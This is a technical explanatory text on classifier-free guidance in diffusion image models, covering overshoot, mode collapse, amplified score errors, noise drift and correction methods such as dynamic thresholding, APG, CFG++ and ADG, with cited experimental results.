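The examples so far have one or two dimensions, whereas images have thousands. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that this difference matters. They analysed a sampler that uses exact scores and adds fresh noise, applied to two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions whose centres are √d from the origin. As d grows, the guided samples approach the true class distribution, whatever the guidance weight.

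Early in sampling, noise hides the class, and guidance pushes samples towards the requested one. At some noise level, each sampling path settles into one class. In high dimensions, the noised classes hardly overlap after that point, so the conditional and unconditional scores are nearly identical and guidance has almost no further effect. The early push has displaced the path, but the class's pull without guidance grows with the dimension and corrects the displacement before the details form. In a finite dimension d, the correction is incomplete, and the remaining overshoot is of order 1/√d relative to the class's distance from the origin.

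Their simulations agree with this. At d = 200, weights of γ = 2.5 and γ = 21 left the distribution almost unchanged. At d = 5, the same weights moved the mean outwards and reduced the spread along the line between the classes from 1.00 to 0.85 and 0.83, respectively.

The fresh noise helps erase the early push's effect on the paths. For a deterministic sampler and classes of variance 1, one can extend the equation for two overlapping classes by multiplying its right-hand side by √d and replacing xu in q with √d·xu. At γ = 7.5, the median sample then ends about 2.1 standard deviations beyond the class mean, and this figure barely changes as d grows. The shift becomes negligible compared with the distance between the classes, but not with their width.

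Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues found that in real image models, as in their Gaussian simulations, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions first rises and then decays during sampling. This supports the account of when guidance acts, but it is weaker evidence that real models reproduce the right distribution. They also acknowledge that the theory does not explain why guidance improves images in practice. There would be little reason to use guidance if it only returned the conditional distribution.

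In *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), Ventura, Achilli and colleagues traced the disappearance of overshoot to the small number of classes. They placed M Gaussian classes at random centres in d dimensions and again assumed exact scores. If M grows more slowly than exponentially with d, the classes stay well separated and the distortion vanishes as d grows. If M grows exponentially, as e^(βd) for fixed β, guidance can remain active until late in sampling, and a shifted mean and reduced variance persist. They derived these results using an averaging approximation from statistical physics, and the results agreed closely with simulations.

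With exponentially many classes, the shift in the mean and the loss of variance both increase with the weight up to a maximum and then decline, because a larger weight generally makes paths settle into a class earlier and leaves more time to recover. If the conditions form a continuum, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the distortion persists in any number of dimensions. For jointly Gaussian images and conditions, subject to a technical condition on their covariances, Ventura and colleagues proved that CFG never brings the mean closer to the centre and never widens the distribution. They conclude that the distortion is caused by overlap between classes, not by low dimension itself.

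It is less clear which case describes text-to-image models. Ventura and colleagues point out that ImageNet has about a thousand concepts and that a typical prompt can combine three to five of them, so the number of possible prompts is enormous. Five concepts give at most 10¹⁵ combinations, or about e³⁵. That is exponential in the dimension if images effectively vary along a few dozen dimensions, but hardly so if the dimension is 16,384, the number of values Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses to represent an image. Prompts also differ by degrees, though, and a photograph can fit many of them, so overlap seems likely even if the number of concepts is modest.

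Measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are consistent with that. Ventura and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts and compared the images' features in two image-recognition networks. As the weight rose, the features' mean moved away from that of unguided conditional samples and their variance fell. But a trained model's scores contain errors, so these measurements cannot show how much of the shift would occur with exact scores.

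### Magnified features and the zero-noise sample

In the examples above, each condition corresponds to a single cluster of data. A real prompt usually covers several kinds of image, such as a bird facing left and a bird facing right. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues derived an exact formula for one such case, with a deterministic sampler and exact scores.

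Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussian clusters. All the clusters have the same covariance Σ, and their means μ_k lie at the same distance from a centre μ̄, measured in units set by Σ. The unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian with mean μ̄ and covariance Σ. They deliberately make it a poor approximation of the mixture because, they argue, unconditional models in practice produce much worse images than conditional ones. A coarse unconditional distribution is therefore more realistic, in their view, than one that contains every cluster in full detail.

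The guided density is then

p_γ(x) = W(x) × Σ_k π_k N(x; μ̄ + γ(μ_k − μ̄), γΣ)

where Σ_k is a sum over the clusters and π_k is the share of cluster k. The sum describes a magnified version of the conditional distribution, in which each cluster lies γ times as far from the centre and has γ times the variance. This accounts for exaggerated features. If one cluster of images differs from the average by having a redder background, guidance multiplies that difference.

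The factor W(x) counteracts some of the spread. It equals

W(x) = γ^(n/2) exp(−(γ − 1)‖y⁻¹(x)‖²/(2γ))

where n is the number of dimensions and y⁻¹(x) is the starting noise from which the guided sampler reaches x, with its length again measured in units set by Σ. W is largest for the *zero-noise sample*, the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero, and it falls towards zero for images that need extreme starting noise. As γ rises, samples therefore concentrate around the zero-noise sample.

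Both effects have the same cause. In this model, guidance multiplies the movement away from the centre by γ. An unguided sampler for the magnified mixture would move in exactly the same way, but it would start from noise with γ times the usual variance. The guided sampler starts from ordinary noise, so it starts near zero too often and far from zero too rarely, and W corrects for this difference.

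With a single cluster, the formula reduces to the first example in this section. Magnification turns N(2, 1) into N(15, 7.5), and W brings the variance back to 1, which gives N(15, 1), centred on the zero-noise sample of 15. With several clusters, W gives more weight to those near the zero-noise sample and skews each cluster towards it. Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that W never concentrates the distribution more than a Gaussian factor with variance γ/(γ − 1) in units of Σ. This variance stays above 1 at every weight.

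They tested the predictions on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B, and on models they trained on ImageNet. As the weight rose, clusters of images moved outwards along the predicted directions, while randomly chosen directions showed no net effect. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since they defined each direction using the cluster's position at γ = 12. The shapes of the clusters are better evidence, because they became skewed inwards at large weights, as the formula predicts.

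Pfrommer and colleagues also chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B produced two kinds of image about equally often at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. Across 512 starting noises per weight, the kind matching the zero-noise sample became more common as γ rose, although the other kind did not disappear. For the zero-noise sample, they used ordinary noise with its coarse patterns removed, because exactly zero noise, which the models were never trained on, often gave images full of artefacts. The experiment therefore tests an approximation to the predicted image.

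The limit on concentration seems to conflict with Bradley and Nakkiran's example, in which the variance from a deterministic sampler shrinks exponentially, because the two analyses assume different widths for the unconditional distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran made it wider than the class, so guidance narrows the class as well as shifting it. Pfrommer and colleagues gave both the same covariance, which removes that source of narrowing, and they call this assumption unrealistic because a real unconditional distribution should be much wider. Their formula therefore explains how guidance selects among several kinds of image, but it probably understates how much variety is lost within each kind. Like the other results here, it assumes exact scores. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that even tiny score errors can carry samples off the data entirely if the weight is large enough.

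## How small model errors carry guided samples off the data

In regions where noised training images are rare, the prior no longer keeps a sample on-distribution, because training does not ensure that the estimated score there points back towards the data. A large guidance weight can also multiply the model's errors.

Training minimizes the average squared error over noised training images, so an error where such images are rare adds little to this average. For example, if one in a million noised images falls in some region, a score error of 10 throughout that region adds only 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001. But the sampler uses the wrong score at every step that a guided path spends in that region.

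The errors also compound. Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Alignment Guidance* that a wrong step in a sparse region degrades the steps that follow. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly describes sampling error accumulating as the guided samples at each noise level move away from the unguided ones.

### How the weight multiplies errors

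Let e_c be the error in the conditional score at some noised image, and e_u the error in the unconditional score at the same image. CFG combines the errors in the same way as the scores:

e_γ = γe_c + (1 − γ)e_u = e_c + (γ − 1)(e_c − e_u)

The second form shows that guidance amplifies only the difference between the two errors. Identical errors keep their original size at every weight. If the errors are independent and equally large, the combined error is typically larger by a factor of

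√(γ² + (γ − 1)²)

which is about 9.9 at γ = 7.5. If they are equal and opposite, the factor is 2γ − 1, or 14.

Real errors probably lie between identical and independent, because a single network usually makes both predictions. If the errors are equal in size and have correlation ρ, guidance multiplies their size by √(1 + 2γ(γ − 1)(1 − ρ)). At γ = 7.5, this factor is 3.3 when ρ = 0.9 and 1.4 when ρ = 0.99, so even closely matched errors grow noticeably. One remedy, guiding with a weaker version of the same model, relies on errors that partly cancel.

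With a separate classifier, the combined error is e_u + γe_g, so the weight multiplies the whole error e_g in the classifier's gradient. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* compared a trained conditional model with an unconditional model plus a classifier and found that their scores differed, although by Bayes' rule they should be the same.

A larger prediction error does not always mean a worse image. Backour and colleagues examined a mismatch between the weight that minimizes squared prediction error and the weights that improve generated images. The error factor alone therefore doesn't determine the weight at which images start to deteriorate. That weight also depends on where the errors lie and whether the sampler can recover from them.

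### A path that swings out and does not return

Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case in which the sampler never returns to the data. The target class is uniform between 1 and 2, and the other class is uniform between −2 and −1. With exact scores and a large weight, however, the path swings far past 2 before the conditional score pulls it back to just inside the edge, as in their first theorem.

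They then made both scores wrong beyond a cutoff R. Below R the scores remain exact. Above it, each score is −x, which is the score of pure noise in their version of the noising process. The deterministic sampler moves at a velocity of x plus the guided score, so beyond the cutoff its velocity is

x + γ(−x) + (1 − γ)(−x) = 0

Once the sample reaches R, it stays there until the end. The guidance weight degrades the sample by carrying its path to this cutoff. Beyond the cutoff, the guided score is −x regardless of the weight.

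This flaw can be almost undetectable in training. At a given noise level, it causes an average squared error of at most a constant times R exp(−R²/2), an expression that falls from 0.03 to less than a ten-millionth as R rises from 3 to 6. So for any error above zero, one can choose a cutoff R large enough to keep the flaw's error below that level, and then a weight large enough for samples to reach R. Chidambaram and colleagues set R = ln(w)/32, where w = γ − 1, and proved that the sample ends exactly at R with probability at least 1 − e^(−w/8). If R is greater than 2, that point is outside the data. This gives their third theorem, that a large enough weight can send nearly all samples off the data at any nonzero level of score error. The result holds even with infinite numerical precision, so it doesn't depend on rounding errors.

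The theorem shows only that, for each level of error, guidance fails for some data distribution and some pair of flawed scores. A different error of the same size might pull samples inwards instead. The proof also needs enormous weights, because ln(w)/32 exceeds 2 only when w is greater than e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to find the smallest weight for which their results hold. The theorem therefore explains how a path can fail to return, but does not estimate how often this happens at γ = 7.5.

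Their simulations are closer to practice. They drew 500 samples from one of two square-shaped classes in a plane, using 1,000 evaluation steps and scores estimated from random draws of the data. At large guidance weights, some samples ended outside their class. They attribute this to numerical instability and errors in the estimated scores.

### Choosing a weight by watching the path

The theorem suggests, as a rule of thumb, using the largest weight at which the path does not swing out and come back. To apply it, Chidambaram and colleagues projected the sampling paths onto the line between the average sample of the wanted class and that of the others, then plotted the mean position along this line. In the two-square simulation, γ = 4 was the best weight they tried. Higher weights produced a clear pullback near the end and less reliable samples.

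They repeated the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating one digit as the wanted class and all the others as the alternative. Again, γ = 4 was the largest tested weight with a steady path, and its samples looked best to them. The choice of γ hardly changed with the digit.

The rule did not work on ImageNet. Chidambaram and colleagues guided Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model with its classifier and found no pullback even at γ = 25. They suspect that ImageNet classes are not separate enough for the pullback to appear along any single direction. They suggest instead using the largest weight at which the finished samples, before clipping, have no pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255.

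By this second rule, γ = 5 was the best of the tested weights for tigers. For killer whales and porcupines, some pixel values were already out of range at γ = 5, so the best weight probably lies between 1 and 5. For basketballs, the out-of-range error did not rise steadily with the weight, and the images were poor at every tested weight. Chidambaram and colleagues call the experiment a minimal demonstration. They used only 25 sampling steps, so coarse steps may have caused some of the out-of-range values. The rule is also lenient, since an image can have every pixel value in range and still look nothing like the training data.

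### Errors that are harmless until guidance moves the samples

The flaw in the theorem lies where data are sparse. Luo and colleagues describe another mechanism, through which errors in regions with plenty of data can also become a problem.

Sampling can be pictured as a cloud of points, each moving according to the score at its own position. A score error adds a little extra movement. Some errors gather points in one place and thin them out in another, which changes the cloud's density. Others only make the points circulate. If a round cloud rotates slowly about its centre, every point moves, but as many points enter each small area as leave it. Errors of this kind in a model's conditional or unconditional score can change which image a particular starting noise leads to, but they don't change the distribution of images in plain sampling.

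Whether a circulating error is harmless depends on where the cloud is. Take the earlier example, with the unconditional cloud centred at 0, the class at 2 and the guided samples at 15, and add a second dimension so that the clouds are round. Suppose the conditional score has an error that circulates around the class centre, with a size of 0.01 times the distance from that centre. This error rotates the class cloud, which keeps its shape because it is round. But the guided cloud is 13 units away, where the error is 0.13, and CFG multiplies this by 7.5 to about 0.98, which pushes the whole guided cloud sideways.

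Luo and colleagues call this *guidance-induced error activation*. It may not occur, and when it does, it may not grow steadily with the weight. If the unconditional score in the example had the same circulating error around its own centre, the two errors would combine into a rotation around 15, which would leave the guided cloud unchanged. Activation also differs from the failure in the one-dimensional theorem, because it requires at least two dimensions; points on a line cannot circulate.

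To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues used a mixture of five Gaussian clusters in 20 dimensions, with one cluster as the target class. They added artificial errors to the exact scores, with circulating errors making up 32% to 47% of the total squared error. They then compared guided sampling with and without the errors at the same guidance weight, so the comparison excludes the overshoot that occurs even with exact scores. The KL divergence between the two resulting distributions splits into a part from ordinary errors, which already changed the density without guidance, and a part from activated errors.

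| γ | KL from ordinary errors | KL from activated errors | Activated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.74 | 7.83 | 74% |
| 12 | 2.48 | 19.36 | 89% |

Each row averages over five sets of errors, each with 512 sampling paths. The contribution from ordinary errors hardly changes, while the activated part goes from negligible to dominant between γ = 5 and γ = 10. A mixture of skewed clusters gave similar results, with activated shares of 68% at γ = 10 and 87% at γ = 12. Luo and colleagues also proved that, for a certain family of Gaussian mixtures and errors, the activated share approaches 100% as the weight grows. In that family, the circulating error turns part of the guidance push sideways. The total KL divergence grows at least as fast as the square of this sideways shift, but the ordinary part grows at most in proportion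 to it.

These figures show the effects that circulating errors can have, but they don't measure those effects in a trained image model. Luo and colleagues chose the amount and form of the errors, and a real network may have fewer of them or have errors that largely cancel.

### Filtering out the circulating errors

The exact score is the gradient of a log-density, so its integral around any closed loop is zero. A network that outputs a separate number for every pixel doesn't have to satisfy this constraint, so its error can include a part that circulates around loops. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second network to output a single number for each noised image, and fitted that network's gradient to the original model's score. Ideally, this *score filtering* removes the circulating part of the error and leaves the rest.

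In a Gaussian mixture with only circulating errors, filtered guidance produced nearly the same samples as guidance with exact scores. When ordinary errors were also present, the distortion they caused remained, as the theory predicts.

Luo and colleagues then tested filtering on the CIFAR-10 models from their weight sweep. They compared original and filtered scores at six weights from 1 to 12, using the same starting noise, label and sampler in each pair. At γ = 1, the two images in each pair were almost identical. At γ = 7.5 and γ = 10, the original scores gave badly distorted images, while most of the filtered ones kept clearer outlines of aeroplanes, cars and animals. Saturation and background noise persisted at γ = 12.

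The images at γ = 1 are nearly identical with and without filtering. Filtering made almost no visible difference to conditional or unconditional sampling and helped mainly under guidance, as error activation predicts. If it had simply made a better model, plain sampling should have improved as well.

The comparison is otherwise limited because it shows only two starting noises per class, judged by eye, with no FID or other measure. The fitted network may also have changed the ordinary errors, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. One could test this by refitting the score with a network whose output is free to circulate and checking whether the benefit disappears. The conditional and unconditional models were also trained independently, so their errors may cancel less than those of a single shared network. The images support circulating errors as one plausible contributor to the damage, but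 do not show how much of the damage those errors cause.

### Score errors and too few steps

Even with perfect scores, a sampler can go wrong if its steps are too large, because it keeps following the score from one point after the correct direction has changed. Taking more steps reduces this error but does not correct errors in the model's scores.

*CAT-Flow* (2026) shows how much the number of sampling steps can affect image quality. It tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at guidance weights (γ) from 3 to 7 and rated the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences, whose scores it multiplied by 10. With a fixed step schedule, going from 12 to 16 network evaluations raised the score by 3.4 points at γ = 3 and by 10.0 points at γ = 7. Coarse steps therefore caused a large share of the apparent damage at γ = 7.

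The same pattern appeared with one of the paper's own methods, which adapts the step sizes to the curvature of the path. Raising the weight from 3 to 7 lowered the score by 2.0 points with 12 evaluations, 0.9 with 16 and 0.1 with 20. The images at γ = 7 may still have been damaged, because preference models can give high scores to oversaturated pictures.

Ho and Salimans's FID at γ = 5 was almost as bad with 1,024 steps as with 128, so coarse steps cannot explain all of the damage. The rest must come from score errors or from the overshoot that guidance causes even with exact scores. These two causes are hard to separate in a real image model, because nobody knows its exact scores.

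### Measuring drift by the amount of noise

The wrong amount of noise for a given step is one sign that a sample has left the expected distribution. In *Mitigating the Noise Shift for Denoising Generative Models via Noise Awareness Guidance*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to estimate the noise level of an image. They applied it to partly generated ImageNet samples and to real images noised to the same scheduled levels. The generated samples looked noisier than they should have, even without guidance.

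One explanation is that accumulated model errors act as extra noise. If the scheduled noise level is σ and the errors have standard deviation σ_e, the actual level is √(σ² + σ_e²). For example, a scheduled level of 0.5 with errors of 0.2 gives about 0.54. The model still receives 0.5 as the noise level, so it denoises the sample as if it were cleaner than it is. *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) deliberately introduced such mismatches and found that they made the network's predictions significantly less accurate. It also found excess noise in partly generated samples.

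Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary CFG somewhat reduced this drift. They suggest that it steers samples towards regions where the model is more confident. The reduction is evidence that guidance does not always push samples off-distribution, and it fits with the improvement in image quality at moderate weights. Drift could still be larger at high weights.

Guidance with an outside scorer can produce large drift. Park and colleagues measured the *Time-Gap*, the average difference between the scheduled timestep and the timestep that a network infers from the sample. When they steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an aesthetic reward, the Time-Gap was 90.0. Adding a correction that follows the timestep network's gradient towards the scheduled step reduced the gap to 28.8 and raised the aesthetic score from 7.9 to 9.1. Neither number is an independent check, because the sampler optimized both.

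Their CIFAR-10 experiment provides better evidence, since FID was not part of the guidance. They steered an unconditional model by applying a classifier to its denoised estimates. As the guidance strength rose from 1 to 5, FID worsened from 217 to 385 and the share of images in the requested class fell from 58% to 29%. With the correction, which restores the expected noise level, FID worsened from 190 to 348 and the share fell from 63% to 41%. The correction helped at both strengths, but most of the damage from stronger guidance remained.

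The correction also helped without guidance when sampling used very few steps. On CIFAR-10, it improved FID from 159 to 119 with five steps, but only from 67.6 to 66.5 with 100. Coarse steps and guidance can therefore both make the noise level drift. Zhong and colleagues note that generation will still fail if the underlying image resembles nothing in the training data, even when the sample has exactly the right amount of noise.

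## Clipping, projecting and rescaling the guidance step

Lowering the weight reduces the damage from guidance, but it also gives up some of the match with the prompt. Several methods keep the weight high and change what the sampler does at each step. They are easiest to compare if we write CFG in terms of denoised estimates:

x̂_γ = x̂_c + (γ − 1)Δ, where Δ = x̂_c − x̂_u

x̂_c is the estimate with the prompt, x̂_u is the estimate without it, and Δ is the update that guidance amplifies. None of these methods requires retraining, and each takes about as much compute as ordinary CFG.

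### Dynamic thresholding

Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, works directly on pixels with values from −1 to 1. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that high guidance weights push the denoised estimate outside this range. The network then continues from an image unlike those it was trained on, and the result looks unnatural or sampling diverges. Clipping every value to this range, which they call static thresholding, prevented blank images, but the colours were still oversaturated at large weights.

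Their *dynamic thresholding* sets s to a chosen percentile of the absolute pixel values. If s is greater than 1, the sampler clips the estimate to the range from −s to s and then divides every value by s. Here is what happens to five pixels with s = 1.5:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided estimate | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Static thresholding | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
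| Dynamic thresholding | −0.27 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Static thresholding makes the last three pixels identical, so any detail there disappears. Dynamic thresholding keeps the third pixel distinct but dims pixels that were already in range.

Saharia and colleagues compared the methods by plotting FID against CLIP score over a range of weights. They report that dynamic thresholding gave clearly better photorealism and a better match with the text, especially at very large weights. But for their main FID result, they used a weight of only 1.35 in the model that generates the initial small image, and 8 in the models that enlarge it. Dynamic thresholding limits the size of the values but does not restore lost variety. It also relies on a fixed range of pixel values, so it does not apply directly to latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a compressed array of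 numbers and then decode it into an image.

### Removing the parallel part

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, proposed a method that does work on latents, *adaptive projected guidance* (APG). It splits the update into a part parallel to the conditional estimate and a part orthogonal to it:

Δ∥ = a x̂_c, where a = ⟨Δ, x̂_c⟩/‖x̂_c‖²

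Δ⊥ = Δ − Δ∥

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean multiplying the two arrays value by value and summing the results, and ‖x̂_c‖ is the norm (length) of x̂_c. Adding the parallel part just multiplies the estimate by 1 + (γ − 1)a, which is much like turning up the contrast when a is positive. APG therefore replaces Δ with Δ⊥ + ηΔ∥, where η is usually 0.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with x̂_c = (0.8, 0.4) and x̂_u = (0.6, 0.5). The update is (0.2, −0.1), with parallel part (0.12, 0.06) and orthogonal part (0.08, −0.16). At γ = 3, CFG gives (1.2, 0.2), which is out of range, while using only the orthogonal part gives (0.96, 0.08), which is in range. At γ = 7.5, using only the orthogonal part gives (1.32, −0.64), which is out of range. Projection therefore raises the weight at which values leave the range, but they still leave it if the weight is high enough.

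APG therefore also shortens Δ whenever its length exceeds a chosen radius r, and it applies *reverse momentum*. This replaces Δ with a running total, equal to the current Δ plus β times the previous total, where β is negative. With β = −0.75, if Δ is the same at every step, the total settles at 1/1.75, or about 57%, of Δ.

Sadat and colleagues tested each change on EDM2-S, a model of ImageNet classes, at γ = 4:

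| Method | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Full APG | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| APG without projection | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| APG without the length limit | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| APG without reverse momentum | 6.85 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Precision was 0.85 with both CFG and full APG. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 at γ = 10, APG lowered FID from 27.5 to 22.2 and saturation from 0.36 to 0.27. On Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, APG lowered saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 but lowered FID only from 26.3 to 25.4.

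Sadat and colleagues conclude that the parallel part is the main cause of oversaturation. In an example image, guidance with only the parallel part added saturation but hardly any quality, while guidance with only the orthogonal part improved quality and added hardly any saturation. The table supports their conclusion less clearly, because the other two changes still lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.37 without projection, which is more than two thirds of the full reduction. The effects of the three changes overlap, and most of the benefit doesn't depend on any single one.

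Other groups have found smaller effects. Song and Lai ran APG on Stable Diffusion 2.1 at γ = 10, and saturation fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026), in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, applied the projection to guidance by a weaker version of the same model. The projection raised the highest usable weight from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3. They measured the parallel part at 50–60% of the update's length, which they call large. But they projected separately at each position of a latent with four channels, and in four dimensions even a random update would have a parallel part of 40–50%, depending on the averaging method. Their measurement is therefore weak evidence that guidance favours the parallel direction.

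APG can also correct overshoot that occurs with exact scores. Sadat and colleagues tested it on two Gaussian classes in 500 dimensions, one centred at −2 in every coordinate and the other at +2. CFG at a high weight carried samples past the class centre and reduced their variety, and APG corrected both problems. The test favours APG because the direction away from the other class is also the direction of the class centre, so projection is almost guaranteed to remove the outward push. Shifting both classes sideways by the same amount would make part of that push orthogonal to the class centre, and projection would leave that part in place, because projection depends on where zero lies. For pixels, zero is mid-grey, so moving away from it means more contrast, but the correspondence is looser for latents.

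### Damping the low frequencies

Reverse momentum weakens pushes that repeat from step to step, and Song and Lai blame such pushes for oversaturation. They split each prediction into low frequencies (broad areas of colour) and high frequencies (fine detail), and compared the low-frequency part with its value one step earlier. Setting the low-frequency part to zero where it had changed least reduced oversaturation in their example images, but setting it to zero where it had changed most did not, and sometimes ruined the image.

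Their method, LF-CFG, halves the low-frequency part of each prediction wherever its change is below the mean plus one standard deviation. It does so only inside the difference that γ multiplies:

v_u + γ[(h_c − h_u) + (m_c l_c − m_u l_u)]

Here v_u is the full unconditional prediction, h and l are the high- and low-frequency parts, and the mask m is ½ in slowly changing places and 1 elsewhere. Because the two predictions have separate masks, the method can also create a push where there was none. If l_c and l_u are both 0.4 but only l_c is halved, their difference becomes −0.2 instead of 0.

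On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Song and Lai compared LF-CFG with CFG and APG:

| Method | FID at γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 | Saturation at γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| APG | 31.5 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| LF-CFG | 30.7 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

LF-CFG did best throughout, but its saturation still rose steeply as the guidance weight increased. Song and Lai acknowledge that the method may weaken useful low-frequency information along with the excess.

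The paper's own tests also cast doubt on the importance of slowly changing regions. One test on Stable Diffusion 3 at γ = 10 raised the threshold to the mean plus three standard deviations, which would cover nearly the whole image, and damped more strongly. Saturation stayed at 0.37 and FID rose only from 32.5 to 33.0. Weakening low-frequency guidance seems to matter much more than where in the image the method weakens it.

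### Changing how the sampler puts noise back

At each step, CFG uses the guided estimate x̂ both as the part of the image that the sampler keeps and to calculate the leftover noise, z − x̂. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, argue that this pushes samples off the data in two ways, since the extrapolated estimate may not resemble a real image and the leftover computed from it is not the right noise. Their method uses the unconditional estimate for the leftover:

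z′ = x̂_u + κΔ + (σ′/σ)(z − x̂_u)

The strength κ normally lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate x̂_u + κΔ is a mixture of the two predictions instead of an extrapolation.

However, collecting the terms shows that this is exactly an ordinary CFG step with weight

γ = κσ/(σ − σ′)

If a step removes 8% of the noise, κ = 0.6 is equivalent to γ = 7.5. In the last step, which removes all the remaining noise, the same κ is equivalent to γ = 0.6. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that CFG with a suitable time-varying weight has the same effect. CFG++ is therefore a schedule for the weight, and most of its steps still extrapolate in the usual sense. The equivalent weight also depends on the number of steps. In their experiments, κ = 1 corresponded to γ = 12.5 with 50 steps and to γ = 5 with 20 steps of a different sampler.

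The gains in image quality were small. Chung and colleagues generated 10,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, pairing each κ with the γ that gave the most similar pictures. CFG++ improved FID from 13.84 to 12.75 at the weakest setting (κ = 0.2, γ = 2) and from 21.23 to 20.88 at the strongest (κ = 1, γ = 12.5), with almost no change in the CLIP score. FID with CFG++ still worsened by about 8 points between those settings, so the method does not prevent most of the degradation caused by strong guidance.

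CFG++ makes the sampling path smoother. Under CFG, the guided part of the denoised estimate changes between steps by γ times the change in Δ, so CFG applies a large push early that later steps partly cancel. CFG++ instead adds κΔ at each step. This helps more with editing, which runs the sampler backwards to find the starting noise for a real photograph. CFG multiplies part of the approximation error in this backward run by γ, while CFG++ multiplies it by the much smaller κ.

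### Rotating the estimate

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, attribute the colour distortion to growth in the norm of the latents. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average norm rose with the guidance weight, and images with larger norms were more saturated. The paper also proves that, for Gaussian classes of equal width, CFG moves every sample from a class on the outside of the data further outwards than plain conditional sampling would from the same starting noise. A class is on the outside if a flat boundary through its centre can have all the other centres on one side.

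Their method, ADG, amplifies the angle between the two estimates instead of the difference. If θ is the angle between x̂_u and x̂_c, then ADG turns x̂_c further away from x̂_u by θ′ = (γ − 1)θ, up to a maximum of 60°:

x̂ = cos θ′ x̂_c + (sin θ′/sin θ)(x̂_c − p)

where p is the part of x̂_c parallel to x̂_u. This is only approximately a rotation, but the result is never more than √2 times as long as x̂_c. For two estimates of length 1 that are 10° apart, guidance at γ = 5 gives a length of 1.27 with CFG, 1.22 with APG's projection alone and 1.08 with ADG.

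Jin and colleagues compared four methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 10 sampling steps and 10,000 captions. A higher ImageReward is better.

| Method | FID at γ = 2 | γ = 6 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 | ImageReward at γ = 2 | γ = 6 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 17.5 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 20.3 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| CFG++ | 17.1 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 0.57 | −0.98 | −1.51 | −1.68 |
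| APG | 17.5 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| ADG | 17.4 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The CFG++ results are hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues set κ = γ/12.5, a conversion taken from 50-step sampling with another model. ADG is stable partly because increasing the weight has no further effect once the angle reaches 60°. Without that cap, FID at γ = 8 was 28.6 instead of 16.7.

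ADG's advantage also shrinks when each method uses its own best weight. The best FID was 16.6 for both CFG and ADG, and 16.1 for APG. The best ImageReward was 0.84 for CFG and 0.97 for both ADG and APG. These results used ten steps, which is very few. With 25 steps on Stable Diffusion 2.1 at γ = 8, CFG and ADG had the same FID, though ADG still had a higher ImageReward (0.47 against 0.40). Jin and colleagues call ADG a heuristic, and it would need changes to work directly on pixels.

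### Four descriptions of one excess

Extreme values, a parallel component, accumulated low frequencies and growing norms are mostly different descriptions of the same excess. The norm is the root of the sum of the squared values, so if it grows, the typical value moves further from zero and more values become extreme. Splitting the update shows where the growth comes from:

‖x̂_γ‖² = (1 + (γ − 1)a)²‖x̂_c‖² + (γ − 1)²‖Δ⊥‖²

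For a small update, the parallel part causes most of the growth in norm, because the orthogonal part contributes only through its square. The parallel part is also a scaled copy of the image, so it consists mostly of low frequencies, as natural images do. If a similar update recurs at every step, the excess accumulates.

The four descriptions do not always agree. A red tint across the whole image is a low-frequency change that can be largely orthogonal to the estimate, and it can raise saturation without lengthening the estimate much. At high weights, the orthogonal part can also lengthen the estimate by itself, as in the 10° example. None of the four explains why the excess arises. The test with two exact Gaussian classes shows that overshoot alone can produce it, and in trained networks score errors may add to it.

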